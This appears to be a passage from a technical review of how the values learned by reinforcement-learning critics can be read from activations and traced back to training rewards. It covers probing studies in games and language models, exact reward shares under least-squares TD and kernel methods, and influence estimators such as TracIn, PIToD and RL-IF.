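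The last row is the most relevant to tracing a value back to rewards, because each box placed on a target gives a reward of 1, so the next target to fill is also the next source of positive reward. That target was the hardest of the four to read from the activations, and editing it had the least effect. The agent's plan seems to consist mainly of box movements. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced such a plan to particular channels of a Sokoban network, where a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box from there in the channel's direction.

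### Reading the critic's value in Sokoban

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also trained probes to predict the critic's output. A linear probe given a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in value, depending on the layer. Probes given one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers checked whether the maps from these single-square probes showed the values of different plans, but found no such pattern.

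They explain that the whole-layer probe indirectly measures how many squares the agent will step on, which almost completely determines the value. The rewards make this plausible. The agent loses 0.1 on every step, gains 1 for each of the four boxes it places, loses 1 for each box it removes from a target, and gains 10 for finishing. Before discounting, every solved level therefore gives a total reward of 14 minus the step penalties, no matter which box goes on which target. Only the time taken varies. With the agent's discount factor of 0.97, the bonus of 10 is worth 4.13 if it arrives on step 30 and 1.66 if it arrives on step 60.

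The shared layers contain a detailed plan, but the critic may use only the plan's length. Bush and colleagues' edits could test this. If the value depends only on the number of planned squares, switching the plan to the long route should lower the value before the agent moves. Changing which box goes to which target, without changing the number of steps, should barely change the value.

### Future moves and final results in chess

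*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines how the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero chooses a move from a single position, without the search that the full engine adds. The network outputs both a move and a value. These outputs share a 15-layer transformer, which keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

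They used 22,500 puzzles, each with one winning line of play, that the network solved but a smaller version of it did not. To find where the network stores important information, they used activation patching. They changed the position slightly, recorded the network's activations, and copied the activations for one square into the network as it processed the original position.

The square where a piece would land on the player's move after next was unusually important. Patching that square in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role reduced them by only 0.55 on average. A probe that compared the activations of pairs of squares identified the landing square with 92% accuracy. The same probe reached only 15% on a randomly initialized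 network, so its accuracy depended partly on what the trained network had learned.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play. But look-ahead may not determine which move the network plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles the network fails, to see whether look-ahead still runs, and argues that learned priors can override it.

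All of this evidence concerns the actor's output. A future move is also different from an expected result, since many sequences of moves lead to a win. Leela's value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, an ordinary critic would output 0 both for a certain draw and for an even chance of winning or losing. Leela's three probabilities distinguish these cases without a probe. An analyst could test whether the critic also uses the planned moves by patching the same squares and checking whether those probabilities change.

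*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) looks for a different kind of information, trying to predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's layers at different stages of training. Leela's design is based on AlphaZero, which also uses one network for moves and values. Some of the concepts come from the conventional chess engine Stockfish, and others concern captures and pawns. Such concepts can help explain why a position has a high value. But a layer could encode the pawns perfectly without encoding whether a draw is likely or a win and a loss are equally likely.

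### Targets in Heist

The University of Cape Town thesis on the maze game Heist also used linear probes to identify the agent's current target, either a coloured key or the gem. Accuracy was 99.3% in the third convolutional layer but fell to 20.4%, no better than chance, in the last fully connected layer. Accuracy for the agent's direction of movement peaked later, at 67.3% in the second fully connected layer. The network seems to compute the target first and then the direction.

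These layers are part of the trunk that the actor and critic share. The accuracy is high because the order of the keys never changes, so the next target depends only on which keys are left, and these are visible in the frame. The network still has to extract this information from the frame, but it doesn't need to predict anything.

Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't use. In the first layer, a probe on all the channels identified the current target only 20.0% of the time, although some individual channels there detected particular keys with more than 90% accuracy.

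The strongest intervention in the thesis set activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze. In a maze with four arms and no locks, this always sent the agent to the one unedited arm. But when the keys and gem changed places, the agent still avoided the edited regions, whatever they contained. The edit therefore controlled where the agent went, not which reward it sought. A critic that used the same activations might estimate the distance to the next target without representing what the target was.

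### Values in Pong

In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues searched for the value itself in agents that played Pong against each other. They mostly studied an agent whose actor and critic were separate networks, so nothing in the critic's layers could be there only to help the actor.

The researchers tried to find the value without labels. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the same moment should have opposite values for the two players. They therefore trained a probe to give opposite answers from the two viewpoints, with an extra term to stop it from answering 0 every time. The probe found directions resembling the value in the critic's late layers. In early layers and in the actor, it tended to find which side the ball was on or approaching. These features also reverse when the viewpoint switches, so they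 satisfy the training rule just as well.

A second set of probes, trained to reproduce the critic's output, did find that output in the actor's layers. This shows only that the layers contain the information needed to calculate a value, not that the actor uses that value to choose its moves. Dumas and colleagues call the project an initial exploration and did not measure how closely any probe matched the critic's output or the actual rewards. The critic was also a poor subject, because its output was mostly close to even until the ball had passed the agent.

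### Value neurons in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for state values in models that generate text. They treated a partly written answer as a state and gave a reward of 1 if the finished answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value of a state is the probability that the model will answer correctly.

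The models in this experiment have no critic, so the researchers trained one, a small two-layer network that takes the activations of one hidden layer as input and learns by TD updates. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights and found that the critic could predict success about as well with less than 1% of its inputs. They call the remaining activations value neurons.

The score for each set of predictions is the chance that a question the model gets right is ranked above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before the model had written anything, predictions from value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Predictions from question length alone averaged 0.62, and for one model they were better than those from the value neurons on both sets. Some of what the probe detects may therefore be a simple property of the input. By the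 end of an answer, the value neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, and tested a model on mathematics problems. Its normal accuracy was 75.2%:

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy over four layers |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
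| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |

In one of these layers, the same edit reduced accuracy on three sets of reasoning questions by 16.0 to 40.2 percentage points but changed it by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall. The neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but this doesn't show that they matter because they encode a value. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary and note that value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons.

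The same study identifies "dopamine neurons" that predict TD errors, which here measure how much each paragraph of an answer raises or lowers the chance of success. Using these predictions to choose between next paragraphs raised average accuracy on mathematics problems to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice. But a TD error is a change in expected reward, so it doesn't identify which outcome is expected either.

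The value neurons also could not separate outcome from reward amount in this experiment, because only a correct answer is rewarded. Separating them would require at least two successful outcomes with different rewards. If a model received a reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0.5 for a correct number without one, a value of 0.5 could mean either that the correct number was certain or that there was an even chance of a complete proof or no reward. An analyst could then test whether the hidden activations differ between the two cases, and whether editing that difference changes the value.

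## When can a value be traced exactly to the rewards in the training data?

An analyst can calculate how much each recorded reward contributed to a critic's values when each value is a weighted sum of the recorded rewards and the weights don't depend on those rewards. A belief map trained alongside a critic can show how much of a value came from gems, but not which gems in the training log.

### Least-squares temporal-difference learning

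The simplest such critic multiplies each feature of a state by a weight and adds the results. In matrix notation, V(s) = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) is the list of features and w is the list of weights. The designer chooses the features in advance, so training changes only w.

For recorded step i, let φᵢ be the features of the state where the step begins, φᵢ′ the features of the state where it ends, and rᵢ the reward. If the step ends the episode, φᵢ′ is 0. A TD update changes w in proportion to φᵢ times the TD error, so over a fixed data set the updates cancel out when

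Σᵢ φᵢ [ rᵢ + γφᵢ′ᵀw − φᵢᵀw ] = 0

Collecting the terms that contain w gives

A w = Σᵢ φᵢ rᵢ, where A = Σᵢ φᵢ (φᵢ − γφᵢ′)ᵀ

Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) solves this equation directly instead of making many small updates. *Reinforcement Learning: Prediction, Control and Value Function Approximation* (2019) gives the solution as w = A⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢ rᵢ. The value of any state is then

V(s) = Σᵢ [ φ(s)ᵀ A⁻¹ φᵢ ] rᵢ

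The number in brackets is the weight of reward i in the value of s. It depends on the features and the recorded transitions, but not on the rewards. Ciosek (2013) notes in *Properties of the Least Squares Temporal Difference learning algorithm* that the same transition model can therefore be used for several tasks with different rewards.

The earlier log has ten episodes, one starting at S and nine at J, with seven apples worth 4 and three gems worth 10. If each state has its own feature, every prize has a weight of 0.09 in V(S), because J's value is an average over ten steps and S is one discounted step away. Each apple contributes 0.36 and each gem 0.90, so V(S) = 7 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.90 = 5.22. The apple from the episode that began at S has the same weight as the other six.

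*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) shows that TD learning and fitted Q-iteration solve the same equation as LSTD when the features are linear. These shares therefore also apply to critics trained with either method, provided the equation has a single solution and training has converged.

The solution is unique only if A has an inverse. Wu and colleagues prove that this requires linearly independent features and a second, usually mild, condition on how the features change from step to step. The second condition fails, for example, if the log has a single step, from a state whose only feature is 9 to a state where that feature is 10. With γ = 0.9, A is 9 × (9 − 0.9 × 10) = 0. If the reward is also 0, every weight fits the data equally well.

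### A value from a reward the state never leads to

Suppose each episode begins at either a red door or a blue door. Opening the red door gives a reward of 10, opening the blue door gives 0, and the episode then ends. The critic has only one feature, "at a door", which is 1 in both states.

With one episode from each door, A = 1 + 1 = 2 and the sum of φᵢrᵢ is 10, so w = 5. Both doors get a value of 5:

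| | Red door | Blue door |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 10 | 0 |
| Critic's value | 5 | 5 |
| Contribution of the recorded reward of 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Contribution of the recorded reward of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic's value minus expected reward | −5 | +5 |

The critic's value for the blue door comes entirely from the red door's reward in the training data. The blue door never leads to that reward, so its share of the blue door's expected reward is 0.

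Both values would still be 5 with a thousand episodes from each door, so more data would not help. With nine red episodes for every blue one, both would be 9. When states share features, the two accounts can differ permanently, even if the policy and environment never change. Giving each door its own feature would correct both values.

A neural network can make a similar mistake even when the two states have different inputs. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) trained critics on 100 random walks in a space with two rooms separated by a wall. Only the lower room contained a reward, and the agent could not cross the wall, so the true value in the upper room was zero. The TD critic still overestimated values there. A critic trained on full Monte Carlo returns had a much smaller error, confined to the area next to the wall.

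Penedones and colleagues explain that the network smooths the sharp change in value at the wall, and bootstrapping then spreads the resulting error. In their simplified model, the error shrinks by a constant factor with each step away from the wall. If the agent moves away from the wall 40% of the time and towards it 60%, an error of 1 at the wall shrinks to about 0.05 ten steps away when γ is 0.9, but only to about 0.64 when γ is 0.99. The researchers did not trace the values to individual rewards, but the training data contained rewards only in the lower room.

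### Averages over neighbouring steps

Gottesman and colleagues show that a second kind of critic has the same property. Their method, kernel-based fitted Q-evaluation, estimates the value of an action by averaging over recorded steps with the same action and a similar starting state. An analyst chooses how close two states must be to count as similar.

The calculation uses two tables. Row i of M averages over the steps that begin near the start of step i. Row i of M′ averages over the steps that begin near the end of step i, with the action that the policy under evaluation would take there. If r is the list of recorded rewards, q the values at the starts of the steps and q′ the values at their ends, then

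q′ = M′ (r + γq′)

q = M (r + γq′)

Substituting the first equation into itself again and again, and then into the second, gives

q = M ( I + γM′ + γ²M′² + … ) r = Φr

The first term averages the immediate rewards of neighbouring steps. Each further factor of M′ links the end of one recorded step to the start of similar steps, so a path can join steps from different episodes. The entry Φᵢⱼ is the weight of reward j in value i. The exact contribution of that reward to value i is Φᵢⱼrⱼ.

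If only identical states count as neighbours, Φ again gives each prize a weight of 0.09 in V(S). If the analyst sets the distance wide enough for the two doors to count as neighbours, both doors get a value of 5, as they do with the shared feature.

### Removing a whole step

A reward's contribution is the amount by which the value would fall if that reward were 0 and the rest of the log stayed the same. The influence that Gottesman and colleagues measure comes instead from leaving out the whole step. For a linear critic this changes A as well as the sum of the rewards. From the equations above, the change in V(s) without step j is

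− [ φ(s)ᵀ A₋ⱼ⁻¹ φⱼ ] δⱼ

where A₋ⱼ is A without step j, and δⱼ is the step's TD error under the original critic. A reward's contribution is thus proportional to its size, while a step's influence is proportional to how far its outcome differs from the critic's prediction. The two can even point in opposite directions:

| Recorded step | Value explained | Contribution of its reward | Change without the step |
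|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the red door | Blue door, 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Opening the blue door | Blue door, 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Getting one of the seven apples | S, 5.22 | 0.36 | +0.18 |
| Getting one of the three gems | S, 5.22 | 0.90 | −0.42 |

Each apple adds 0.36 to V(S), but leaving out an apple episode that began at J raises V(S), because apples are worth less than the average prize. If all ten prizes were worth 5.8, each would contribute 0.52, but leaving out any one of those episodes would not change V(S).

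Repeating the whole fit for every missing step would be slow. For linear critics, Gottesman and colleagues use a standard formula to update the inverse matrix after each removal. For kernel critics, they calculate the change along two routes:

- Directly, when the missing step was one of the neighbours in the average for the value in question. The average then covers the remaining neighbours only.
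- Indirectly, when the missing step began near the end of some other step k. This changes the estimated value of what follows k, which has the same effect as a change in k's reward. Φ carries that change back to the value in question.

In the ten-episode log, removing a gem step directly lowers V(J) by 0.47, which indirectly lowers V(S) by 0.42. If the removed step was the only neighbour at the end of k, the estimate there falls to 0. The printed formula has the wrong sign for this case, but the text around it is clear. The formula also reuses the Φ from the full data, so it is exact only if no path through the data comes near the removed step twice.

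Because of the indirect route, every step on the way to a large reward can have a high influence. Suppose the only recorded path to a reward of 10 has four steps, with no similar steps nearby. With γ = 0.9, the value at the start is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Removing the second, third or fourth step breaks the path and lowers the value to 0, so each of these steps has an influence of −7.29, although only the last one carries a reward. Gottesman and colleagues often saw such sequences and suggest showing an expert just one step from each.

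In 200 simulated data sets, an agent moved through a two-dimensional space. Steps on the way to reward had much more influence where data were sparse than where they were dense. Steps in an equally sparse region that led to no reward had very little influence.

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) measured the effect of a penalty separately from the effect of the whole update that included it. They trained a driving agent in a simulator with tabular Q-learning and recorded every update. They then replayed the log from the same initial table, leaving out selected updates or removing only their penalties. In one state, the agent's Q-value for braking and steering left was 6.14 higher than its Q-value for driving straight on. Driving straight on from that state had taken the car off the road once during training, for a penalty of 100.

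Leaving out that one step reversed the preference, to −1.49. Keeping the step but removing its penalty left a preference of 0.48 for braking. The penalty therefore accounts for 5.66 of the total effect of 7.63. The other 1.97 comes from the rest of the step's reward and from the step ending the episode.

The distinction also affected the agent's driving. On one training route, the original agent reached the goal from all 40 test starts. The agent reached it from 27 starts when Irfan and colleagues left out all the steps with safety or task violations, but from only 9 when they kept those steps and removed the penalties. Each stage was trained only once, so the exact figures may not be typical.

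### Simulated cancer treatment

Gottesman and colleagues flagged any step whose removal would change the estimated value of a policy by more than 5%. In a simulator of tumour growth, they evaluated a policy of 15 months of chemotherapy followed by 15 months without it. The recorded treatment followed this policy, except that 30% of the time it was chosen at random.

| Data | Flagged steps | Error in the estimate |
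|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data, predictable tumour growth | None | Below 1% |
| Less data, predictable growth | A sequence that ends where no similar data exist | 38% |
| Slightly random growth | Several, close to the expected course | 8% |
| More random growth, with extreme outliers | Several that depart sharply from the expected course | 23% |

The second case doesn't require an expert's judgment, because the estimate depends on a path that has no continuation in the data. In the last two, the researchers argue that a clinician would accept the typical steps and reject the atypical ones, but they don't report asking one. They chose all four cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often the method would detect a bad estimate.

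A second analysis used importance sampling, which averages the returns of whole episodes after weighting each episode by how likely it would be under the policy being evaluated. Three versions of this method gave three different lists of the five most influential episodes in the same data, so an episode's influence depends on the estimator as well as the data.

### Intensive-care records

The researchers then applied the kernel method to records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. They used 346 intensive-care stays to build a policy and another 346, containing 6,863 steps, to evaluate it. The policy chose the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded states. Rewards ranged from −1 to 0 and depended mainly on the next blood pressure reading.

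The method flagged six steps. An intensive-care doctor on the team reviewed charts of the treatments, blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness, including the periods before and after each flagged step. The paper reports the doctor's conclusions for two of the six steps.

In the first, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply but staff gave no treatment. This one step had a 29% influence on the estimate. The patient was alert and the other readings were stable, so the doctor concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In the second, the patient's consciousness and blood pressure declined suddenly, but the records showed no treatment until the next step. The doctor attributed the apparent delay to an incorrect time stamp.

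In the first case, the team replaced the low reading with the patient's last normal one. In the second, they moved two fluid treatments one step earlier. Neither step was flagged after its correction. This shows that the estimate had depended on questionable records, but not that the corrected estimate was closer to the truth, since nobody knew the policy's real value.

The first case also illustrates how a step's influence can differ from its reward. If the next reading was normal, as the doctor's account suggests, the flagged step had a reward of 0, which added nothing to the estimate. The step would have influenced the estimate by making it look as though patients with very low blood pressure recover without treatment.

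### Why deep critics lack exact shares

Computing each reward's exact share of a value requires the whole training log, because A and Φ depend on every recorded step. It also requires features, or distances between states, that do not depend on the rewards.

The policy must stay fixed too. *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Precup and Pineau, 2014) describes a related kernel method that looks for the best policy by taking the highest value over the available actions. If an agent at J can choose between an apple worth 4 and a gem worth 10, the value of J is 10, all of it from the gem. But if the gem's reward were 0, the value would fall by only 6, because the agent would take the apple instead.

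Deep critics usually meet none of these conditions. Their hidden layers learn features from the same rewards being traced, so changing one reward can change the weights on all the other rewards. Many agents also discard old data, and their policies change during training, so a different reward early on could have led the agent to collect different data later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that replaying a fixed log cannot, in general, reveal this effect on data collection.

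With a suitable log, an analyst could freeze a deep critic's hidden layers and refit only its last layer with LSTD. Each reward's share of a value would then be exact for the refitted critic, but the shares would not account for any difference between its output and the original critic's. The calculation would also take the hidden features as given. If the hidden layers gave the red and blue doors identical activations, it would trace the blue door's value to the red door's reward without identifying which training experiences had made the activations identical.

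## How well can influence methods trace the values of deep critics?

Influence methods estimate how an experience changed all of a network's weights, whereas exact shares take the critic's features as given. In deep reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly used influence methods to explain an agent's actions or the total reward it collects, not the value of a particular state.

### Retraining without one experience

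Leave-one-out retraining applies Gottesman and colleagues' definition of influence to a deep critic. The analyst removes one experience (a recorded step), trains a new critic from the same initial weights, and measures the change in V(s).

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues point out in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (2024) that a typical agent with a replay buffer collects about one new experience per update. An agent that trains for a million updates therefore has about a million experiences to test, and testing them all, at a million updates each, would take a trillion updates.

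Noise is another problem. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *RL-IF* that removing one record usually changes the final policy very little, while chance events in the environment make retraining runs differ. The analyst therefore has to repeat each comparison many times or remove many records at once.

### TracIn with a state's value as the target

TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020) estimates an experience's influence from a single training run by adding up its effects over all the updates that used it. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) derives the formula from a first-order approximation, which treats the network as linear over one small update.

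Let ∇V(s) be the list of derivatives of V(s) with respect to the network's weights. An update on step i moves the weights by −η∇ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on that step and η is the learning rate. The resulting change in V(s) is approximately

−η ∇V(s) · ∇ℓᵢ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The standard TracIn formula has the opposite sign because it measures how much an update lowers the target.

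For a TD critic, suppose step i leads from state xᵢ to xᵢ′ with reward rᵢ. The loss is half the squared TD error, ½δᵢ², where δᵢ = rᵢ + γV(xᵢ′) − V(xᵢ). TD learning treats the target rᵢ + γV(xᵢ′) as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient, so ∇ℓᵢ = −δᵢ∇V(xᵢ). The score of step i for the value of s is then

TracIn(i, s) = Σ η δᵢ ∇V(s) · ∇V(xᵢ)

The sum covers every update that used step i, with δᵢ and the gradients as they were at that update. A step scores highly if its outcome differed from the prediction and changing the value of xᵢ also changes the value of s. The scores of all the steps add up to roughly the total change in V(s) during training.

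TracIn can detect when a reward affects other states' values through shared weights. In the earlier example of the red and blue doors, the critic has one feature that is 1 at both doors. If its weight starts at 0 and η is 0.5, opening the red door for a reward of 10 raises the weight to 5. TracIn's score for the red step's influence on the blue door's value is 0.5 × 10 × 1 × 1 = 5, which correctly traces that value to the red door's reward.

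### The path that bootstrapping hides

TracIn can miss a reward that reaches a state through bootstrapping. In the earlier two-episode example, with a table and η = 0.5, an apple and then a gem raised V(J) to 6, and a later step from S to J raised V(S) to 2.7. In a table, changing the entry for J has no direct effect on the entry for S, so ∇V(S) · ∇V(J) is 0. The table compares TracIn with the results of replaying the log after a change:

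| Recorded step | TracIn score for V(S) | Change in V(S) without the step | Change in V(S) if the step's reward were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple at J | 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Gem at J | 0 | −1.80 | −2.25 |
| From S to J | +2.70 | −2.70 | 0 |

TracIn attributes all of S's value to the step from S to J, which had no reward, and none to the gem. The gem changed V(J), which later became part of the training target for S, but TracIn treats that target as a fixed number. If the gem were ten steps from S instead of two, its effect would have to pass through nine such targets.

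In a neural network, S and J share weights, so the gem step would probably have a nonzero score, possibly a negative one. But this score would depend on how similar the two gradients are, not on whether S leads to J.

An analyst can recover the hidden path by carrying each change forward through the later updates. Leaving out the gem step lowers V(J) by 4. In the next update, that lowers the target for S by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and V(S) by half that, or 1.8, which matches the result of replaying the log without the step. In a network, the analyst would need to know how every later update depends on the weights, including through its target, because treating the targets as fixed would hide the path again.

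### Masks that must be in place before training

Hiraoka and colleagues' Policy Iteration with Turn-over Dropout (PIToD) estimates an experience's influence without retraining. Before training, it assigns each experience a random mask that switches off about half of the network, so updates on that experience use and change only the other half. After training, the analyst reverses the mask to run only the half that those updates did not change, and compares its output with the full network's.

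Masking individual weights made the agents learn worse, so the researchers built each actor and critic from 20 small networks and switched whole networks on or off. A single experience had a negligible influence, so they assigned one mask to each group of 5,000 consecutive experiences and measured the influence of the group rather than of individual rewards.

A test of PIToD on four simulated movement tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid) measured self-influence, which compares how well the two halves of the network fit an experience. The half that trained on the experience should have the smaller squared TD error. It did for more than 90% of experiences in each task, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a similar test of the actor, the figure ranged from more than 70% in Hopper to more than 90% in Humanoid.

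This is a weak test for tracing values. It shows that training on an experience improves the fit to that same experience, but it doesn't compare any estimate with actual retraining or show how the experience changed the value of another state.

PIToD is much faster than retraining. For Humanoid, it took about 140,000 seconds, or 1.6 days, which the paper rounds to one. Hiraoka and colleagues estimate that retraining without each of about 300 groups of experiences in turn would have taken more than 462 days. Retraining without each individual experience would take 5,000 times as long.

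Bootstrapping causes a problem here too. Suppose a critic has four small networks. The gem step trains networks 1 and 2, and the step from S to J trains networks 2 and 3. Network 3 never trains on the gem step, but its target for S comes from the combined output of networks 2 and 3, and network 2 has learned about the gem. Reversing the gem's mask leaves networks 3 and 4, which are supposed to be free of the gem's effect, but network 3 has picked up some of it through its target.

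Hiraoka and colleagues prove that the unused half is free of the experience's influence, but their proof assumes that each masked network depends almost entirely on its own experience, so that targets for other experiences are unaffected by the one under study. This assumption is hard to reconcile with bootstrapping. Two random masks also agree in about half of their entries, so reversing one mask removes part of the influence of other experiences.

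The researchers also used the method to repair agents. They ran ten training runs per task, selected the two with the worst results, and switched off the group of experiences that appeared to do the most harm. In Hopper, this raised the average return from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. In Humanoid, it reduced a measure of the critic's error from about 30 to 20. Some of the gain may come from selection, because picking the best of many partial networks would tend to improve the result even if the masks didn't isolate the influence of any experiences.

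A further experiment, on eight other control tasks, gave the agent 5,000 misleading experiences midway through training. Their rewards had the wrong sign and were 100 times too large. As a group, these experiences had a strong self-influence on the critic in every task but one, so PIToD could usually locate them. However, PIToD also estimated that they reduced the critic's error. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the misleading experiences may have interfered with learning from the others.

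An analyst could apply PIToD to a chosen state by comparing the state's value in the full network with its value in the half-network. But the masks have to be in place from the start of training, and they change what the agent learns. Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge that the method may therefore be unsuitable for estimating how experiences influenced an agent trained without masks.

### Influence within one round of PPO

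PPO works in rounds. The current policy collects a buffer of records, the algorithm trains on that buffer for several passes, and the next round starts with new data. Hu and colleagues use TracIn only within a round, where the buffer is fixed, so they don't have to work out how a record affected the data the agent collected later.

They use two targets. The first is the logarithm of the probability of a chosen action in a chosen state. The second is a substitute for the expected return:

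Average of log π(a|s) × Â(s,a) over the records

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the recorded action and Â(s,a) is its estimated advantage. The average rises when the policy makes actions with a positive estimated advantage more likely. Neither target is a state's value.

Hu and colleagues found that the records with the most harmful scores often had inaccurate advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, they checked the estimates by simulating many continuations from the same state and action. Many of the harmful records had an estimate with the wrong sign, so the update encouraged a bad action or discouraged a good one. PPO calculates advantages from the critic's values, so these records can help an analyst find states where the critic misled the actor, but they don't show which earlier rewards caused the critic's error.

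Leaving out harmful records also let agents match ordinary PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds across the tested environments, while leaving out random records made training worse. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them. Hu and colleagues think this is because the influences of separate records don't simply add up.

An analyst could compute the scores for V(s) instead, but they would cover only the current buffer. PPO's training targets for the critic usually combine rewards from the buffer with values the critic had already learned. A gem from an earlier round may affect the new targets only through those old values, so it would get no score. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot be clearly interpreted as the effect of removing a record. TracIn also assumes plain gradient descent, while many agents train with Adam, an optimizer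 that adjusts the step size for each weight.

### Following a change through later rounds

Liu and colleagues' method, RL-IF, extends the calculation over several rounds. It starts with how leaving a record out of one update would change the weights. It then estimates how the altered weights would change each later update, and carries the result forward. This is the optimization effect. From the next round onwards, it adds a sampling effect, because a policy with different weights would choose different actions and collect different data. Finally, it multiplies the accumulated weight change by the gradient of the target. A single backward pass through the training history scores all the records.

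In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Liu and colleagues found that some records seemed harmful in the short run but were beneficial in the long run. When they kept the later data fixed, TracIn's scores closely matched the results of retraining over one round but not over longer periods. RL-IF's accuracy declined much more slowly over the five rounds they tested.

For a harder test, they let the retrained policies collect new data. On the movement tasks Ant and HalfCheetah, they trained agents for two consecutive rounds. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, added up the scores in each subset, and retrained 32 times without it. They then measured the rank correlation between the summed scores and the actual effects, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. In FrozenLake, they compared scores with the effects of leaving out single records, using an ordinary correlation:

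| Task | TracIn | RL-IF, optimization effect only | RL-IF, both effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| FrozenLake | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

RL-IF is better than TracIn on Ant and HalfCheetah, but its correlations are still low. With roughly bell-shaped data, a rank correlation of 0.2 means the scores put about 57% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the retraining runs may explain some of the disagreement. In FrozenLake, TracIn scored higher than the version of RL-IF with only the optimization effect, but both averages had standard errors of about 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

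The sampling effect made almost no difference on Ant and HalfCheetah but appeared to matter in FrozenLake. The learning rate in FrozenLake was 50 times as high, and the loss had much less curvature. Liu and colleagues describe FrozenLake as a case where the correction for sampling is useful, but leave open the question of when such effects dominate.

These results don't show how well RL-IF would trace a critic's value, because its target is the same kind of substitute return that Hu and colleagues use. An analyst could use the gradient of V(s) instead, but would also have to account for changes in the critic's own targets. In practice, Liu and colleagues estimate the sampling effect from action probabilities alone. That estimate doesn't appear to include how an altered critic would change the advantages and value targets in later rounds.

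### Replaying old data or collecting new data

The question "What if this experience had not affected training?" can mean two things. The analyst can keep all the later data unchanged and retrain on them, which Rege calls replay. Or the analyst can keep the history only up to that experience and let the altered agent collect new data, which Rege calls conditional intervention.

The answers can have opposite signs. Suppose an agent reaches J in two episodes and can choose each time between an apple worth 4 and a gem worth 10. At first, the actor picks each prize half the time. It takes the apple in the first episode, and after training on this success it always takes the apple. With η = 0.5, V(J) rises from 0 to 2 and then to 3.

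Now suppose the agent does not learn from the first episode:

| Later data | V(J) after the second episode | Change from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded apple | 2 | −1 |
| New data, if the actor takes the apple | 2 | −1 |
| New data, if the actor takes the gem | 5 | +2 |
| Average over new data | 3.5 | +0.5 |

On replay, the first apple seems to have raised the value of J. But when the agent can collect new data, the apple lowers the value on average, because it stops the agent from trying the gem.

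Rege proves that the signs can also differ in a two-round bandit, where a learner chooses between two options with different chances of reward. His example is an unrewarded choice of the worse option, which steers the learner towards the better one. But his update rule for the bandit leaves the policy unchanged when the reward is 0, so the example doesn't fit the rule.

Rege proves that replay can't, in general, reveal the effect on data collection, even if the analyst knows the probability of every possible continuation under the original agent and how the altered agent would respond to each one. He constructs environments that are identical in all these respects but give different results when the altered agent collects its own data. The analyst would also need to know how the alteration would change the probabilities of the continuations. In the apple example, replaying both possible second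 episodes gives values of 2 and 5, but not the chance that the altered actor would take the gem. The average is 3.5 if that chance is 50%, but would be 2.3 if it were 10%.

The analyst can work out the change from recorded data, by reweighting the recorded continuations with importance sampling, if three conditions hold. The learner must affect future data only through its choice of actions, the analyst must know the policy and the update rule, and the original agent must have had some chance of producing every continuation that the altered agent might produce. The last condition fails in the apple example, because the original agent never takes the gem in the second episode.

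Replay can still be a good approximation when learning is slow. For the same kind of bandit, Rege proves that the gap between replay and new data shrinks at least as fast as the square of the learning rate, provided that the policy never comes close to ruling out either option. Methods that look only a few rounds ahead are also approximate, and Rege shows that their error depends on how far the change in the weights spreads, how strongly it affects later data, and how much the final result varies with those data.

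### Attribution to whole trajectories

The distinction disappears in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set without collecting new data. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) attribute an offline agent's decision to groups of trajectories, which are complete sequences of states, actions and rewards.

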